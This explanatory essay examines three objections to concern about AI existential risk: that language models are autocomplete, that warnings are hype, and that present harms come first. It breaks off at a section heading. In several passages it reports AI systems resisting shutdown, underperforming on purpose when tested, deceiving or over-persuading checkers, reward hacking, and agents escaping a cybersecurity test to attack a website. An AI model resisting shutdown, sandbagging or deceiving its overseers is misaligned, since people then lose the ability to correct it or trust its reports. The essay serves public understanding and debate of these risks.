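# Three objections to concern about advanced AI: that it is autocomplete, that it is hype, and that present harms come first

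## What the concern is, and what each objection denies

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. Some of the field's best-known researchers and the heads of several AI companies want governments to act on this risk. Many other people disagree, and their three most common objections are that today's AI only predicts the next word, that the warnings are marketing, and that harms already happening deserve the attention instead.

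The phrase "stochastic parrot", for a language model that joins words by probability without reference to meaning, dates from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and calls for reducing it to be "a global priority".

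The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, Bill Gates, a US congressman, and professors who study pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that Meta's leaders had not signed, and also calls for action on the damage AI is already doing. Less than a day later, the Los Angeles Times published *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), with a headline that went on to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A resignation in September 2026 reopened that argument about motives.

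### How a chatbot is made

A large language model, the core of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. The network consists of many simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "kettle" might be one token and "unstoppable" three.

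In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict each next token in existing text. Given "Bring the water to the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next word in the text is "boil", so an algorithm adjusts the weights to make "boil" slightly more probable next time. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The result is a "base model", which will continue any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to be helpful.

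In post-training, developers show the base model examples of the answers they want, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. People sometimes do the scoring, but in mathematics and programming a computer can do it by checking whether the answer is right or the code runs. The model still writes one token at a time, but training now pushes it towards whatever scores well, which need not be the most likely next word in anyone's text.

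Many recent models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered that it was a sugar cube and justified this line by line. A model with them compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering that it was a coffee bean.

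An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. To build one, developers connect a model to software that treats some of its output as commands, such as searching the web, running a program or clicking a button. The software returns the result as more text, which the model uses to select its next action. "Autocomplete" describes pretraining well, but how well it describes the finished agent is disputed.

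### The case for concern, step by step

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the argument out as six premises and put a probability on each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, confines himself to one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Boiled down to four steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities at the tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
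2. The people who build them may be unable to specify the aims they want, or to check which aims a system has actually acquired.
3. Most aims give a system that plans ahead a reason to resist correction and to gather resources.
4. If such a system is capable enough, people might not be able to stop it.

Step 1 requires less than popular discussion suggests. That discussion tends to focus on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Carlsmith puts little weight on such an explosion. His argument requires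 systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to represent how power would affect those plans.

Carlsmith supports this step by pointing out that the brain's limits are specific to brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about two billion cycles, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling, but it is very little evidence about whether present methods lead past it. Brookings cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up then-current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question was about scaling, and Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and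 to extra computing when a model is used.

The failure in step 2 is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Small cases are easy to find. Brookings describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting points in a racing game. It learned to circle around picking up points and never finished the race, because the developers had rewarded the wrong thing. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had learned the wrong aim even though the reward was correct.

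Checking is probably the harder half. The 2026 report cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at persuading the people who checked them, although the answers were right no more often than before. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on a test of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training like today's could teach a very capable system to deceive people because deception earns reward, so it would look aligned when it was not. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, often from set-ups that researchers designed to draw the behaviour out. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

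Misaligned behaviour does not always start with reward. *Teaching Claude why* examines such behaviour in Anthropic's own model. The company's researchers considered two possible causes. Post-training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and post-training might have failed to remove it. They now believe the second is largely responsible.

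Philosophers argue most about step 3. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and it will stop pursuing its aim if someone rewrites that aim. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any task. A competent planner will therefore tend to find the same intermediate goals useful whatever its final goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. This requires neither malice nor fear of death. Carlsmith's example from existing systems is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated players. The players earned reward only for hiding or for seeing hiders, yet they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled those objects tended to win.

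Carlsmith also says that the thesis does not cover all misaligned behaviour. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A and none to town B. That is misaligned and could do serious harm, but it threatens nobody's long-term future unless the AI starts hacking into other computers to plan better, or resists the engineers who come to remove it. He treats the link between the two kinds of behaviour as an empirical claim, and says training might break that link by instilling a habit of never considering plans that involve such hacking or resistance.

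Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the link needs much more support than it has. A system may have many aims, and if one of them is to respect human wishes, it will not necessarily try to survive just because survival would serve another. The argument also has to hold in the case that matters, where the system's continued operation would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would set back a great many aims. This is a strong objection to treating step 3 as if it always held. But it depends on step 2, because it helps only if developers manage to build in the restraining aims and give those aims enough weight.

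Thorstad finds the experiments no more convincing. In the most comprehensive one he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 2 percent or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Nothing dangerous was at stake in any of these runs, and the models had a task to finish and no hint that the interruption served a purpose. The study is good evidence that current systems sometimes work around an off switch, but weak evidence about a system on the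 brink of causing a catastrophe.

Step 4 depends partly on the system's skill. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists what an advanced system might do to avoid interference. It might copy itself across servers as computer worms do, win people's trust, acquire money, or exploit security flaws in the software that runs banks and governments. The paper adds that companies and armies that fear falling behind may hand over decisions voluntarily, because paying humans to check each one is slow and expensive. Carlsmith compares the general worry with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the cleanup, as an AI system might.

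Opportunity matters too, and people control much of it. The 2026 report says the danger depends on what a system can reach, whether a customer-service window or a power grid, and on what its operators permit it to do there. The report concludes that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for a loss of control, chiefly because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. It also says that the length of task an agent could handle had been doubling about every seven months, so that conclusion is likely to go out of date quickly.

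Carlsmith multiplied his premises together and put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that all doomsday scenarios of this kind depend on a long series of ifs, any one of which could fail (quoted in Yampolskiy 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). He is partly right, since six premises at 80 percent each give a conclusion at about 26 percent. Multiplying the premises should therefore lower the estimate, but it cannot establish that the remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

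AI could also lead to catastrophe without most of the steps in this chain. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish the danger of AI with its own aims from the danger of accidents and of people misusing AI, especially to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. The system was not superintelligent and had no aims of its own. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, and it is uncertain how much the need for materials and laboratory skill holds people back. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, according to the 2026 report, their tests could not rule out that the models would help a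 novice make such weapons.

### Where the objections bite

People who share the concern have been collecting objections to it for years. In 2021 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted them into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compiled a larger list and arranged it by the type of mistaken thinking they saw behind each objection. Both lists are useful records of what people were saying, but they are not neutral, and Yampolskiy's comparison of sceptics with climate change deniers probably persuaded few of them. His 2021 taxonomy has no category for the objection that the warnings are advertising. He expected commercial interest to lead AI companies to play down the danger, as tobacco companies once did.

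Among the critics, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. A considerable number of those claims tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. The criticism of those papers is fair, but the four steps don't require consciousness, and Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, define the relevant abilities purely by a system's observable behavior.

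The autocomplete objection is that a system which only predicts the next token lacks the abilities the case requires, and that more of the same training will not supply them. It denies step 1, and if it is right, the later steps do not follow. A person can accept its claim about present systems without accepting its claim about where present methods can lead. The objection is weaker against concern about misuse, because a working recipe for a poison is dangerous whether or not the system that wrote it understood it. To answer that concern, the objector has to show that the recipes do not work.

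According to the hype objection, the people warning about AI gain when it looks powerful, so their warnings are no evidence of danger. This denies none of the steps in the argument for concern, but it takes away the main reason most non-specialists have for believing them, which is that someone like Hinton or Altman says so. Learning that an expert had something to sell may discredit their unsupported word, but it need not discredit their arguments. Experiments that companies run on their own models fall somewhere in between, because readers have to trust the company to have reported them fully.

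The third objection holds that AI systems already in use are doing damage, through biased decisions, fraud, fake images or errors in war, and that this damage should get attention and money first. The objection could be right even if all four steps are true, because it concerns what to do first. A Brookings commentary accepts that building superintelligence before anyone has solved misalignment would be extremely risky, but still argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Part of its reason was that such systems looked remote in July 2025, so its priorities depend on a forecast as well as on values. Bengio and colleagues, writing in 2023, reject the choice between present and future risks because the two often share causes and remedies.

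The three objections are logically independent. A company might exaggerate the danger of its product for profit while the product really was dangerous, and a sincere scientist with nothing to sell might be wrong about what language models can do. Someone can often call AI both mere autocomplete and a serious present harm without contradiction, although the two claims may seem to conflict, because a weak system can do a great deal of damage when people trust it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". A program that wrongly flags benefit claims as fraudulent, for example, does more harm the more faithfully officials follow it.

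Other present harms happen because AI works well. A cloned voice has to be convincing to cheat people out of their savings, and a program needs some skill to break into a hospital's computers. Job losses could happen either way. An employer might replace a translator with a system that translates as well as she does, or with a worse one that costs almost nothing. Anyone who believes both that AI cannot really do the work and that it is taking people's jobs must assume that the second case is the common one. Pointing out that AI predicts the next word doesn't establish this, because it is a question about wages and quality.

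## The case that language models are only autocomplete

The most careful version of the autocomplete objection comes from linguistics and is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) responded to colleagues who had written that language models "understand" or "comprehend" text. Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means. The models in question, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, are tiny by current standards, but Bender and Koller meant their conclusion to apply to a model of any size.

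The case depends on how Bender and Koller define "form" and "meaning". Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to convey or bring about. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the sounds. Intents can also concern non-physical things outside language, such as bank accounts, computer file systems and imaginary worlds.

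Recovering the intent usually takes more than knowing the language. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener has to know that Napoleon posed with a hand inside his coat, and guess that the photographer wants that pose.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller tell a story to show what a learner misses if it has only form. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

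O handles small talk well, because small talk is mainly social and replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object. It can only look for earlier messages with similar wording, perhaps about mangos and nails, and send what B sent then, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A might well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer depends on knowing what bears and sticks are like. O doesn't know, and A would discover this from its reply.

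Listening for longer would not help O, because the cable carries only the words A and B use to express their intents, and O cannot guess an intent and then check the guess. Memorising good replies would not work either. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would need to store infinitely many replies.

Bender and Koller also give two shorter, less dramatic examples. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program and give the output. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Their point in calling these tests ridiculous is that the training data left out exactly what a person who knows Java or English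 has learned, which makes the tests unfair.

Children do not seem to be a counterexample, because research that Bender and Koller cite suggests that they need more than hearing a language to learn it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it.

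The story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. But Searle assumes the answers are perfect and asks whether anything in the room understands them. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Bender and Koller also acknowledged that their argument does not cover every kind of training data. A system could conceivably learn meaning from photographs matched with text, records of whether conversations succeeded, or exercises in which someone has marked one sentence as following from another, to the extent that the data reflect what people intended. Critics pointed out that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner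 able to recognise and use these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the code and what it does. On their own terms, then, a model that also trains by running programs and checking the results does not learn from form alone.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on their example of a bear attack. One completion advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also asked the model to continue "Three plus five equals". Its completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one contained no number. Bender and Koller wrote that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

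Within months, the blogger Gwern Branwen replied by giving similar prompts to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Bender answered that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input, and so from a language model's, not whether O could fool A. Koller held on to the prediction, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. A test could in principle count against Koller's version, although he set no date and named no particular test. Bender's version concerns what went into the model, so nothing the model writes could count against it.

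### What the parrots paper was mostly about

The parrot comparison appeared a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about other matters. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Timnit Gebru led Google's AI ethics team at the time and lost that job because of the paper, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell was a fourth author, listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

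BERT had 340 million weights in 2019, and by 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues began with the environmental effects of this growth. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from English models while nobody built comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

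"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticized the text used to train language models. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly to do with sex. That removes pornography, but also some writing by and for gay and transgender people. Models trained on such datasets pick up their biases. BERT, for example, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The paper recommended that developers budget for documenting their data and collect only as much as they could document.

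"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" famously describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. The paper also states that a model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers who study the insides of these networks dispute the claim about a model of the world.

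"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns about how convincing a language model's output can be. It gives the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Israeli police arrested him after the site's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them". Readers have less reason to suspect an error when a translation is fluent, and nobody is answerable for the words as a human translator would be. The paper also cites a demonstration in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, an ability that would give extremists an easy way to fill a recruitment forum with apparent sympathisers.

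"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that high scores on language tests don't show that a model understands language. It cited an experiment in which researchers took an argument-comprehension test on which BERT had done surprisingly well and added negated versions of its questions, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. BERT's score fell to chance. The paper predicted that bigger models would keep beating such tests, and asked whether this would teach anyone how to build a machine that understands language.

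### Why readers find a mind in the text

If chatbots understand nothing, we need to explain why so many people feel that they do. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, begins her explanation with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules. If the user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because therapists of some schools can turn statements into questions without knowing anything about the world. He assumed that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it, and psychologists talked about using it to offer therapy to more people.

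Linguists have found that readers work out what a writer meant by drawing on everything they believe about the writer and about what the two of them both know, not just by decoding the words, as people tend to assume. To do this, readers have to imagine a mind behind the text. They do so by reflex, even when the text comes from Gemini or ChatGPT and, as Bender put it to El País, there are only numbers behind it.

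She thinks companies encourage this. A chatbot calls itself "I" and shows moving dots while it computes a reply, as a messaging app does while a friend is typing. She said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that both were design decisions and that there is no "I" inside the system.

This is probably the strongest part of the case, and it does not depend on the octopus thought experiment. If readers would sense a mind whether or not one was there, then sensing one is no evidence of a mind. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months and feels sure that it understands is in the same position as Weizenbaum's secretary, and whether the system does understand has to be settled some other way.

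The same worry motivates the campaign against words such as "thinks". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) cite a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it does some part of understanding. Bender and Inie think "reasoning" and "chain of thought" repeat the mistake. They also object when people write that they "asked" a chatbot something and it "told" them the answer, because both verbs imply that the system meant to communicate.

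Bender and Inie also complain that this kind of language hides who is responsible. "ChatGPT helps students" presents the software as the one acting and leaves out the people who built it, sold it or chose to use it. They would rather describe what someone uses a system for, and what goes in and comes out. They prefer to ask what a model is "good for" than what it is "good at", because "good at" implies that it has skills. They admit that this wording feels awkward at first.

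Bender applies the point to tests of "reasoning" as well. She argues that people who claim a model can reason are extrapolating from its scores on a finite set of questions. Her alternative explanation for the scores is that the system repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. In her view, the claim lacks support until someone has a theory of how the system gets its answers.

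Some people accept the description but say it fits humans too. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to weaken a phrase that was bad for his company's claims. She also rejects the premise, arguing that the idea of the brain as a computer is a metaphor and that earlier centuries had their own. Descartes described the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery, and in the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano.

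### Three claims in one phrase

"It's just a stochastic parrot" can mean that a language model works by predicting text, that it does not understand what it produces, or that it will never be able to do certain things. People often shift between these claims without noticing, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that introduced the phrase, does not support all three in the same way.

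They plainly assert the claim about mechanism. It describes how a model produces text, so no exam result could refute it. But the word "just" does not occur in the 2021 sentence. In a talk notice, UCLA Library (2023) summarized Bender's view as being that language models are "nothing more than" ungrounded text synthesis machines. That was the host's wording, but hers is similar. In the encyclopedia article, she writes that today's chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form".

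Another part of the case is that language models do not understand, but the meaning of this claim has changed. Under the 2020 definition, understanding means connecting words to something outside them, and a model trained on captioned photographs might do a little of that. Bender now says that there is no mind in the system, which is a larger claim, because a system could connect the word "dog" with pictures of dogs and still have no mind.

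Bender makes stronger claims about the limits of language models' abilities than the 2021 paper does. She told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*). She told El País that the products clearly cannot work the way their sellers claim. Unlike the claim about mechanism, these claims about reliability can be checked by counting right and wrong answers.

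Bender and Mitchell both published essays on the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, and Mitchell's was titled "No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 definition was about language models, which are only one part of what people now call AI. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who admires the 2021 paper, went through the passage line by line and said he became more disoriented about how its claims differ from what people say they are. He offers a modest definition of a parrot as a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. He had most trouble with the statement that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. He explained on his blog, Cybernetic Forests, that he no longer uses the parrot metaphor for agents and speaks of "stochastic flocks" instead.

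The limits justify dismissing warnings about AI only if they also hold for future systems, whatever else developers add to the training. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 paper argues that they will. Bender rejects the warnings as sales talk, but the octopus argument covers only systems that learn from form alone.

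## The case that the warnings are hype

People who call warnings of AI catastrophe "hype" can mean that the technology is weaker than its makers claim, or that talk of its danger serves as advertising, and many critics believe both. In *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, published in The Indian Express, a policy scholar at IIT Bombay writes that language models generate statistical patterns without sophisticated reasoning, and that describing them as "agents" that send each other "messages" makes them sound like humanlike workers with immense productive potential.

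The claim that AI systems are weaker than advertised doesn't imply that warnings about them work as advertising, or the reverse, since a company could frighten people about a product that really is powerful. Testing the systems can settle the first claim. The second is about what warnings do for the people who sell AI, so it needs evidence about investors, customers and governments.

### How a warning can sell

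In 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so helps to advertise it. The term applies to social media as well as AI. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw picks it up from the writer Cory Doctorow, who complains that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", technology supposedly amazing at making people buy things. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls a similar point by the journalist Joseph Bernstein. People who blamed Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data, for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were supporting Facebook's sales pitch, because advertising that could swing a referendum could presumably also sell products.

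In the AI version of the argument, a system that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily capable, so investors will want a share of it, businesses will want to use it, and governments will want it before their rivals have it. Techdirt quotes Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers.

Most companies do not warn the public that their own products are dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report on the possibility that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds the idea absurd and thinks AI companies do much the same. A warning can advertise a product only when the danger comes from the same ability that makes the product useful. A truck's risk of catching fire is unrelated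 to how much it can tow, but an AI system that could break into a bank's computers could probably also repair the bank's software.

If warnings do work as advertising, companies should talk freely about dangers that imply their AI is capable, and much less about it inventing facts or making biased decisions. The examples in Parmy Olson's Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, fit this fairly well. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of existential risk. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in February Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would automate all professional tasks within 18 months. But Olson chose these examples to make her case, and companies also publish research on their own models' misbehaviour, which is closer to Ford's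 burning truck.

Olson adds a second mechanism, trust. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses in their own argument, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. On this account, a warning makes the speaker look honest, whether or not it makes the product look strong.

### Salespeople who mean it

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic revived this argument in September 2026, said his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that it could be sincere and still be advertising. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that talk of doomsday helps them do so "intentional or not". He argues that if a technology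 seems able to wipe out civilisation, it will also seem able to handle work emails.

This version doesn't require the people giving the warnings to be insincere, because it concerns the effect of a warning rather than the reason for it. It predicts that money will keep coming in after the warnings, and it has. Serazio points out that the 2023 letter asking for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But the money would also have come if investors thought the products were useful. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence that the warnings themselves made people invest or buy more.

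If warnings sell AI, they probably sell it to investors, large businesses and governments rather than to the public. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Advertisers offered AI to organise book clubs, write children's fan letters and help with eulogies. So when companies pay to reach the public, they try to make AI look friendly. Serazio also calls the technology deeply unpopular, so fear is unlikely to win over ordinary customers.

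Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), also accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them. He asks why anyone who saw a 10 percent chance of human extinction would keep building the technology, and answers, "The risk is the justification." The argument is that if conscientious people stop, reckless people will get there first. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. On this account, the danger makes the product look impressive and also gives a company a reason to exist and to hurry.

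We would then expect alarm about AI to lead to new AI companies and bigger models, and it has. But someone who sincerely accepted the argument about reckless rivals would also start companies and build bigger models, so the pattern cannot show whether the argument is right. It is also evidence of how well the belief suits the business, which is a good reason to examine the belief carefully.

Seymour also thinks the warnings exploit an ambiguity in the word "goal". Researchers say a model has a goal when they mean it behaves regularly, much as someone might say a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. In the extinction scenario, this goal then becomes a real cause, which can produce further goals such as avoiding shutdown. He applies the point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According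 to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), which summarises his article, he says OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions for the test and the programs did what their developers had set them up to do.

He is right that a model can have a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one, without wanting anything. But the argument for concern depends only on how the model behaves, as with the hide-and-seek players that learned to lock up the blocks. Not everything went to plan in July either, since the test's designers were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, as The Indian Express notes.

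Bender goes further than Serazio or Seymour. When El Español asked her whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. In her view, the people who say AI will kill everyone and the people who say it will solve every problem both present AI as inevitable and imminent, and both assume that companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. She thinks journalists then ask only whether the machines will be good or bad, and the public concludes that it should buy them soon.

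The word "strategy" implies intent, but the point about a shared story does not depend on it. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the industry promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. If Bender and Ball are right, the same people should often both promote AI and warn about it, and critics who reject the whole story should get less attention. Altman, for example, signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI. Ball complains that interviewers respond to insiders with wonder and either ignore other critics or label them "sceptics".

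Still, two opposed groups can share an assumption because it is true. Engineers who want to build a dam and villagers who live below it agree about how much water it will hold. Bender answers that the all-powerful machines are a fantasy, so her version of the objection, unlike Serazio's, depends on the separate claim that the technology is weaker than advertised.

### The "own goal"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In March 2026 he nonetheless accused many of the people who share that aim of having made things worse. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that campaigners who said artificial general intelligence was nearly here wanted to slow the industry down, and instead gave it free publicity. They were more useful than paid advertising because they looked independent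 of the companies. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.)

Marcus is as concerned with governments as with investors. Amodei had refused to let the US defence department use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, reacted angrily and signed a contract with Altman's OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because campaigners had spent years telling Washington that this technology would decide the fate of nations. He fears that, as a result, governments will use unreliable systems in war, and nobody will listen to warnings if a truly dangerous system arrives later.

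This version works only if the campaigners are sincere, since an own goal is an accident. It predicts that officials who heard the warnings would try to acquire the technology faster rather than restrain it, and that they would cite the warnings as their reason. Hegseth's behaviour fits the first prediction. Marcus offers no evidence for the second, and a defence secretary might want a useful tool without having read anything about extinction.

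His complaint also combines a claim about publicity with a claim that AGI is not near. The publicity might have helped the industry even if the forecasts were right. In that case the campaigners would have been unlucky or naive but would not have oversold anything.

### Tobacco in reverse

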